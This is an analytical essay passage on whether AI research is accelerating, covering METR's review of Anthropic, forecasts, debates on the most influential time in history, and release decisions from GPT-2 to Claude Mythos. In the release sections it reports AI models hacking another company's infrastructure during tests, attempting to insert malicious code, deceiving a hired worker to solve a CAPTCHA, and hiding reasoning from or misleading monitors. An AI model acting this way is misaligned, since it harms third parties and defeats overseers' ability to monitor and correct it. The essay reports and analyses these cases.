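The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. This fits nostalgebraist's argument that Anthropic sped up only in late 2025. If that is correct, part of Anthropic's doubling is a change OpenAI had already gone through.

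METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

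Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what the evidence was. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

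METR's access showed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

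### One step, a faster trend or a loop

Three explanations fit METR's result. Mythos Preview could have been a single jump, with progress at the old pace before and after it. The pace could have doubled around October 2025 and stayed there. Or AI could be speeding up AI research, in which case the pace should keep rising.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, but that its internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Brinsa likewise reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible.

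We can roughly calculate what later data should look like. We assume that Anthropic's old rate was 13.6 points a year and that its models are evenly spaced in time. We measure the new rate with a line that leaves the old trend in October 2025. The single step is Mythos Preview's 5.8 points in April 2026. In the loop, the pace starts at the old rate and doubles every year.

| Measured speed-up after | Single step | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
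|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 is closest to a pace that doubled once and stayed there. A single step falls at the very bottom of the 1.5–2.8 interval, so it is unlikely but not excluded, especially since other analyses gave figures as low as 1.1. A loop can look less dramatic than a single step in its first year, because the extra progress has had little time to accumulate. The difference should be much clearer by October 2027. If the measured speed-up has fallen by then, Mythos Preview was mostly a one-time gain. Comparing the second year's slope with the first year's would help distinguish a loop from a lasting change in pace.

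Comparing models of the same size would help too. If the gain came from moving to a larger tier, later Opus models should stay near the old trend line. If research has become faster, they should rise further above it with each release. Other companies' data would show whether the change is specific to Anthropic.

Better data may be hard to get. Bot Mutiny says that METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A loop could therefore look like a slowdown if the tests no longer have enough difficult questions.

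Revenue has no maximum, but the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if none of them speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and at those rates the total accelerates as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. A capability frontier can likewise accelerate without any company improving faster than before.

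### How much faster must researchers be?

If a company's researchers work twice as fast, its models improve less than twice as fast, because the company also needs computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working.

Capability depends on the amount of computation used in training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. If training computation still grows at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast, assuming they used to provide half of the growth. If they used to provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

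Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power for experiments is fixed. Labour must therefore become four to nine times as productive for progress to be two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this requirement to perhaps ten times, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. In an informal poll in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, although METR treated that as very loose evidence.

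Other estimates of this relationship differ widely. Anthropic said in April that a fourfold gain in productivity sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the real gain was probably not close to fourfold. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

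If progress rises as a power of labour, Anthropic's figures imply an exponent of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.40. A 12-fold gain in labour would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 or 2.7, respectively, and METR's estimate falls in between. This uncertainty matters for forecasts because a tenfold speed-up would require researchers to become about 300 times as productive with the higher exponent and about 200,000 times with the lower one.

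More direct evidence on labour is limited. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and AI may well write less concise code than people do.

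### Would a loop keep accelerating?

For the loop to accelerate, each improvement in AI must save more research effort than the next one requires. Cotra notes that the human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace. If AI gains slow down, diminishing returns will bring progress back towards the old trend.

Computing power could be the tighter limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This experimental computing power is separate from the training computation that METR ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same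 factor, labour contributes 55% of the logarithmic gain. Applying this fraction to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

If so, continued acceleration depends on chips and electricity as well as on better AI. Companies can move computing power from customers to research for a while, but not indefinitely. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR could look for them.

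The change could be more sudden if AI is missing a skill that research depends on, because a small improvement in that skill could greatly increase the pace. Suppose AI does nine tenths of research work 100 times as fast as people, while people still do the last tenth at the old speed. The whole process is about nine times as fast as before. If a new model can also do the last tenth 100 times as fast, the speed-up rises from 9 to 100. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though some researchers saw early signs that it can. Even if a new model gained the missing skill, capability would rise over the following weeks or months, not at the moment the model appeared.

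A sudden increase in computing power could also cause a large jump. The increase could come from a new data centre, or from a decision to train a much larger model, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos Preview. The jump would be largest if researchers already had better algorithms but lacked the computing power to use them.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, debated these arguments at length in writing in 2021. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether a long series of slightly weaker systems would transform much of it first.

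Christiano argued that somebody will build an AI that is merely good at a valuable task before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. Because many companies look for such opportunities, he expected them to invest in the weaker version and use up the cheap improvements. In a 2018 essay, he had applied this idea to the economy, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

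Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, but humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not get even part of the way. The difference may have come from a few pieces that chimpanzee brains lack. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to limit weaker AI's effect on economic output, so output might give no warning even if capability rose gradually.

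Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Something nobody was optimising can improve very quickly once it starts to matter, but AI companies are already trying hard to make their systems useful. AI Impacts' survey gives each side some support. Measures close to a technology's purpose had fewer discontinuities, but aeroplanes still brought a sudden jump in the speed of transatlantic travel.

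Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction to disagree about. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. By itself, this is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, doubling the odds in its favour. It is also evidence about the speed of progress, and a series of small steps could have produced the same result.

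The events of April 2026 fit Christiano's argument about competition fairly well. Anthropic had a model far above its own trend, but within sixteen days a competitor released one that scored less than a point below Fable 5. That comparison covers only public models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger internal models and can run them with far more computing power. If a company used such models to improve the next generation, competitors might not be able to close the gap by copying what it sells.

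Yudkowsky has also compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which the chain reaction could sustain itself once each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission. A tiny increase in that average took the reactor past the threshold, and the number of neutrons then grew smoothly, doubling about every two minutes, with no sudden jump. A feedback loop in AI research could likewise produce extremely fast progress without any single large jump.

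Christiano also currently expects continuous progress but thinks it could be fast. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment

METR's estimate surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which puts progress five months ahead of the scenario.

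The group's milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers over the best human team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Ege Erdil, who co-authored the study of machine-learning benchmarks that found shrinking improvements, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and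 that even a 20% chance called for serious preparation.

Patel (2026) is closer to Kokotajlo, arguing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

All these forecasts depend heavily on how quickly the loop accelerates, and METR's data cover at most its first year. Forecasters who expect automated research within a few years should think it much more likely that the largest jump comes late than the exchangeable baseline implies. Erdil's forecast favours a late jump less strongly, but still leaves well over a decade of further releases.

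However, none of the forecasts is about the size of a single jump. Suppose automated research raised the frontier by 140 points a year on Epoch's index, ten times the recent rate. With nine record-setting releases a year, the average jump would be about 16 points, more than twice o1-mini's. If companies instead released a record-setting model every week, the average would be 2.7 points, and o1-mini's jump could remain the largest. How often companies release models could therefore determine when the public sees the largest jump.

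## The most influential time in history: MacAskill's argument and Ord's reply

The largest jump in capability might not lead to the most consequential decision, so when that decision will come is a separate question. Philosophers have debated a more general version of that question. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two founders of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), later disagreed about how plausible his claim is before considering any evidence.

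### What MacAskill means by influence

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) defines one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second. Both altruists care about the very long-run future and must spend the resources directly instead of investing them.

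Influence in this sense depends on how much a single altruist can achieve, not on how important the events of the time are. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but it had about five times as many people, so a single altruist might have achieved more in the seventeenth. Influence also requires knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history, but had no way to know it, was not influential.

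MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, an investment grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this growth is a strong reason to wait unless the present is exceptionally influential.

Two views imply that we are living at the most influential time in history. On the "time of perils" view, humanity can already destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent this, and the danger will pass if we survive the next few centuries. On the "value lock-in" view, some technology will soon let whoever controls it fix their values indefinitely. MacAskill associates this view with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expect that technology to be AI more capable than humans.

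### A prior that treats everyone alike

MacAskill's post gives each century a prior probability of 1/*n* of being the most influential, where *n* is the number of centuries civilisation lasts. This is the exchangeable baseline, applied to centuries instead of jumps. The later paper applies it to people. If *n* people will ever live, your prior probability of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*. With 100 trillion people, the chance of being among the top million is one in 100 million.

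To raise that to one in ten, you would need evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. MacAskill compares it with the factor of about 3 from a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance. A factor of 100 is conventionally considered decisive. The arguments for the perils and lock-in views are informal, and MacAskill doesn't see how they could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

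We accept some very improbable things on ordinary evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe what we see when someone deals the cards. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time should make us suspect our own reasoning in the same way. People have wrongly believed this about their own time before. In ancient China, the Qin statesman Li Si urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

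In the 2019 post, MacAskill adjusts the prior for the ways in which the present is unusual. He puts the chance that this is the most influential century at roughly 0.1% to 1%, and calls that range very unstable.

### Ord's prior

In the discussion of MacAskill's post, Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but thought the prior was wrong. Human extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so the chance that a given century is decisive should fall over time.

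If the event has a known chance *p* in each century that begins without it, the chance that it first happens in century *k* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1), which falls exponentially. If nobody knows *p*, Ord suggests Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* centuries without the event, its chance of happening in the next one is

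1/(*n* + 2)

Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, that gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. The chance is then 1/(2*n* + 2). (Ord's wording makes *n* the number of the coming century, but both formulas require the number of past centuries, which is what Ord's calculations use.)

Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rules put the chance of a decisive event this century at 1 in 2,002 and 1 in 4,002. Ord thinks it better to measure time in human lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so on this measure the next century equals a twentieth of history so far. The chance rises to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

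### Both priors in the fifth century

Suppose a civilisation has had four centuries without a decisive event and is now in its fifth. The table gives the chance that the fifth is the most influential under MacAskill's prior, and the chance that it contains the decisive event under Ord's.

| Total length (centuries) | MacAskill, 1/*n* | MacAskill, first four ruled out | Ord, Laplace's rule | Ord, Jeffreys prior |
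|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 17% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 17% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 17% | 10% |

The two approaches give similar answers for a civilisation that lasts ten centuries. Their answers differ more as the future gets longer, because MacAskill's prior depends on the total number of centuries, while Ord's depends only on the number that have passed.

Laplace's rule puts most of the probability on the earliest centuries. At the start, the chance that the event first happens in century *k* is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), or 50% for the first century, 17% for the second and 8% for the third. Ord mistakenly says that centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 all have the same unconditional chance. Their chances are about 91%, 8% and 0.9%. The chance for each period is roughly constant, at about 90%, only if the event hasn't happened before it. Ord later correctly says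 that the unconditional chance declines as 1/*k*².

The decisive event should therefore probably have happened already. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 2,000 centuries without such an event is 1 in 2,001. Ord conceded that this counts against the prior but didn't think it was enough to reject it. His preferred choices reduce the problem. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance to 1.3%, and measuring history in lives, as 20 periods of equal population, raises it to about 13%.

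A commenter raised the more serious objection that, if we start out unsure which prior of this family is right, such a long past without decisive events should favour the priors in which they are very rare. Ord agreed that this would reduce or even remove the advantage over MacAskill's prior.

### A first or a maximum?

MacAskill objected that Ord's probabilities don't add up to 1. If there will only ever be three people, Laplace's rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which total 3/4, even though one of the three must be the most influential. The missing quarter is the chance that no decisive event ever happens. The total is therefore correct for Ord's question, which allows for that outcome, but not for MacAskill's question of who is the most influential.

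MacAskill also objected that, by Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were going to follow. Ord replied that the rule is meant for cases where the future population is radically uncertain, or where an early event rules out later ones, and not for cases like this.

One commenter distinguished the first year in which someone is named Steve, which is likely to come early, from the year with the most Steves, which could easily come late. Ord's rule is about firsts, while MacAskill's is about maximums, such as the largest jump in AI capabilities. A big early jump doesn't prevent a bigger one later, so Ord's rule is no reason to expect the largest jump early.

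Ord connects the two questions by arguing that a century in which humanity dies out or locks in its values has a decent chance of being the most influential. That seems right if people at the time could have changed the outcome, but otherwise the century would be decisive without being influential in MacAskill's sense.

MacAskill also pointed out that Ord's result depends on when we start counting, for example from the first humans or the industrial revolution. Counting lives reduces this dependence somewhat, because early populations were so small that moving the start within prehistory changes little. Starting from the industrial revolution would still change the result a lot.

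### Early choices and later ones

Carl Shulman, whom MacAskill credits as a major influence on the argument, gave two reasons to expect influence per unit of resources to fall over time. Populations will probably grow, so each person will control a smaller share of the total. And the longer we wait, the more likely extinction or lock-in will already have settled the outcome.

MacAskill accepted that earlier generations should get more weight, but thought Ord's prior gave them too much. The later paper adds that living early, by itself, makes someone little more influential, because the first person ever to live has only twice as many lives ahead as the median person. This is a good answer about the number of lives, but it doesn't address Shulman's second reason, which is about whether anyone can still affect those lives.

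MacAskill does allow for that risk, but he includes it in the discount rate for future spending rather than in influence. A donor has to combine the two. If the risk of extinction or lock-in is 1% a century, there is a 37% chance that the future is still open after 100 centuries and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. Leaving aside investment returns, a time 1,000 centuries away would have to be about 23,000 times as influential as the present to be worth waiting for.

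Neither of Shulman's reasons guarantees that the most influential time comes early, because people also need something they can influence and enough knowledge to do it well. MacAskill imagines a world where nobody can predictably improve the long-run future until computers are the size of solar systems. The most influential time would then come late, even though the population would be enormous by then.

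### Short futures and long ones

MacAskill originally estimated that civilisation would last a million centuries on average, and took one in a million as the prior that this century is the most influential. William Kiely pointed out in the same discussion that one should average 1/*n* over the possible lengths of *n* centuries, not divide 1 by the average length. If the risk of extinction is 1% a century, civilisation lasts 100 centuries on average, but the chance that the first is the most influential is about 4.65%, not 1%. Putting the average number of further jumps into the baseline formula would be a similar error.

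MacAskill conceded the point but replied that the extra probability comes from short futures, in which being the most influential matters much less. Kiely's example supports this, since futures of more than 100 centuries contribute only 0.2 of the 4.65 percentage points. MacAskill therefore restricted the claim to long futures, and in the later paper he asks whether we are among the most influential people "out of a truly astronomical number".

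Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called our time the hinge of history partly because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive, so if we knew it was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real risk of extinction. This makes the prior much higher. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, someone alive today has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people, present and future. MacAskill's prior was one in a million trillion, for a future of a trillion trillion people. Mogensen's is still low, but much weaker evidence could overcome it.

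Shlegeris (2020) argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that the improbability lies mostly in how early we live, rather than in how influential we are. If civilisation has a vast future, it is astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion people, but given that we are, it isn't so surprising that we are also influential. Shlegeris estimates that about a tenth of those people are alive today, so living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as living this early. Anyone who finds the coincidence too great should therefore doubt that the future is long, or that we are early, before doubting that early people have great influence.

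The same reasoning makes it awkward to use MacAskill's prior to argue for saving. If investments can grow for thousands of years, the earliest investors have far better opportunities than almost anyone else who will ever live. Shlegeris points out that a prior against our being exceptional also counts against our being in that position.

### Is influence increasing?

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, and accepted slavery as natural. MacAskill would rather such a person had passed resources on to us than tried to improve the distant future directly. If influence has grown with scientific and moral knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, later people should be more influential than we are. This is an upward drift, like the warming that makes later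 temperature records more likely.

Mogensen replies that even if spending does more good than it used to, this isn't enough to show that we should wait. The choice depends on how spending compares with investing, and the value of investing may have risen just as fast. Shlegeris accepts that influence is probably still increasing, but doubts that this can go on for long if the increase comes from a rising risk of extinction. For civilisation to have a very long future, that risk must eventually fall almost to zero.

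MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would then produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as today's can therefore last for only a short part of a long history, and humanity is more likely to discover decisive technologies during that period. By the time of a later interview, *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he had moved somewhat towards this argument and regretted that the debate had focused so much on the prior.

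However, fast growth could continue for centuries. MacAskill thinks there is a good chance that influence will peak in the next few millennia, but sees no strong reason to think it is peaking now.

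## Release decisions from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos: which carries the highest stakes

AI companies have to decide every few months what to do with a new model, so a century is too coarse a unit for them. The stakes of such a decision depend on the difference in harm or benefit between the developer's options, not on the model's total effect. Suppose a model would cause $1 billion of damage a year, and a competitor will release an equally capable one in six months. Withholding the model prevents at most $500 million of damage, because the competitor's model will cause the rest anyway. If the developer had a three-year lead, withholding it would prevent up to $3 billion.

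Substitutes can appear much faster than that. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

Before releasing a model to the public, a developer decides whether to train it, whether to let its staff use it, and perhaps whether to offer it to selected customers. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review. Selected organisations got access six weeks later, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale nine weeks after that.

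Each step in a release exposes more people to the model, but harm can occur before the last step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, while OpenAI was still testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

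### GPT-2 (2019)

In February 2019, OpenAI had a model, GPT-2, that could write a plausible page of text. It published only a much smaller version because it feared misuses such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam, which it listed in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had little evidence of how likely these misuses were. OpenAI said that it was unsure about the decision and that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to give people time to discuss what developers should publish.

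Over nine months, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In a survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, so there was little reason to withhold the larger one. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

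The stakes of OpenAI's decision about releasing GPT-2 turned out to be low. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of this class for around $20. The post also quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark compared the episode to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

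### GPT-4 (2023)

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and more than 50 outside experts looked for dangers before OpenAI released it the following March. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper but was not vastly better at this than earlier models. The Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. In one exercise, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment.

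These tests left a lot unknown. The centre had only early versions, which it could not train further for the task, and the version OpenAI released was better at some of the relevant skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* reports that the centre itself called its testing insufficient. Willison quotes Clark, who wrote about a week after the release that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's capabilities.

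OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the release would affect competition, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce what OpenAI called "acceleration risk", the danger that companies would race each other, lower their safety standards and develop more advanced AI sooner. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly for this reason, and didn't wait any longer.

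GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but its effect on competition is harder to judge because nobody can observe how fast competitors would have moved if OpenAI had waited until September. The best score on Epoch's index barely rose in the year after the release, so if GPT-4 started a race, it took more than a year to produce much more capable public models.

### Mythos Preview (April 2026)

Anthropic knew much more precisely what it feared from Mythos Preview than OpenAI did with GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which compares the two decisions, reports that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

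Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because both attackers and defenders could use the model's skills. It gave access first to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company judged that catastrophic risks remained low.

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this head start would last only six to 18 months before competitors had similar models. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. The delay therefore had a measurable benefit, although nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

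Anthropic's next decision is harder to defend. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called strong. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled the model for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow way around the safeguards. By September Anthropic had launched updated versions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

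### Keeping stronger models internal (November 2026)

By August, Anthropic had another model that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. It was noticeably better than its predecessor at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

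In November, the debate turned to whether to release future frontier models to the public at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

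The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said on the record that more senior employees are more concerned (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. An internal-only policy would prevent public release, but the company would still train the model and could use it to build the next one, while outsiders would know less about what it could do. Society would still get some of the benefits, since an unreleased version of Claude has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, and companies could sell products based on a model's work without selling access to the model. But only the company that built the model would have direct use of its abilities.

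### Why a small step can matter more than a large jump

The release decision with the highest stakes is not necessarily the one that involves the largest jump in capabilities. o1-mini raised the record on Epoch's index by more than Mythos Preview probably would have. But it scored 26 points below Fable 5, and releasing it did not give attackers anything close to Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws.

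Suppose the damage a model could do doubles with every five points of capability. A jump from 100 to 110 then raises the possible damage from 1 unit to 4, and a jump from 150 to 152 raises it from 1,024 to about 1,351. The second jump is a fifth of the size but adds more than 100 times as much possible damage.

The stakes of a release also depend on the number of users. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, few people outside research had used a language model. Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If each user faces the same small risk, a hundred times as many users means a hundred times the total harm, even if the model is no more capable.

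By these standards, the November 2026 decision probably has the highest stakes of the four. It concerns the most capable models and is the only one where many insiders doubted that the company could control the model at all. However, how the companies train and use the models may matter more than whether they release them. Of the decisions whose results we can already see, withholding Mythos Preview has the best evidence of a large effect.

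### A model of ten releases

A simple model shows how much rising stakes increase the chance that a late release decision carries the highest stakes. Suppose there are ten releases, and the typical stakes rise by 30% each time. The actual stakes vary around the typical level, with Gumbel noise of scale 1 in their logarithm. At any given typical level, a release at the 95th percentile therefore has 58 times the stakes of one at the 5th.

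The formula for Gumbel noise with drift, derived earlier for temperature and sporting records, gives the chance that release *k* is the most consequential:

1.3ᵏ / (1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3¹⁰)

The last release has a 25% chance of being the most consequential and the first has a 2% chance, compared with 10% for each if stakes had no trend. The last five releases together have a 79% chance of including the most consequential one. The last release is therefore the best single guess, but it has a 75% chance of being wrong.

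The last release has a 41% chance of being the most consequential if the noise scale is 0.5 instead of 1, and a 17% chance if it is 2. Nobody has measured the growth or the noise for real releases, so these numbers only illustrate how the two interact.

### When a release can end the series

Now suppose that each release has a chance *h* of being the last, for example because it leads governments to ban any more. The tenth release then happens with probability (1 − *h*)⁹. Seen from the start, the expected stakes of release *k* are its typical stakes multiplied by the chance that it happens at all, which makes them proportional to

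[1.3 × (1 − *h*)]^(*k* − 1)

They fall over time if 1.3 × (1 − *h*) is below 1, which means *h* above 23%. (Typical stakes replace the ordinary average here because with this much noise the average is infinite. The chance that a release both happens and exceeds some very high fixed level falls under the same condition.)

| Chance that each release ends the series | Chance that the tenth happens | Expected stakes of the tenth (first = 1) | Chance that the first is the most consequential |
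|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10.6 | 2% |
| 10% | 39% | 4.1 | 20% |
| 20% | 13% | 1.4 | 34% |
| 30% | 4% | 0.4 | 46% |

The last column compares only the releases that happen, and ignores any harm or benefit from the series ending. Even when *h* is 20%, someone planning from the start should care slightly more about the tenth release than about the first, although the tenth will probably never happen, but at 30% the first matters more. Shulman expects influence to decline over the centuries for the same reason.

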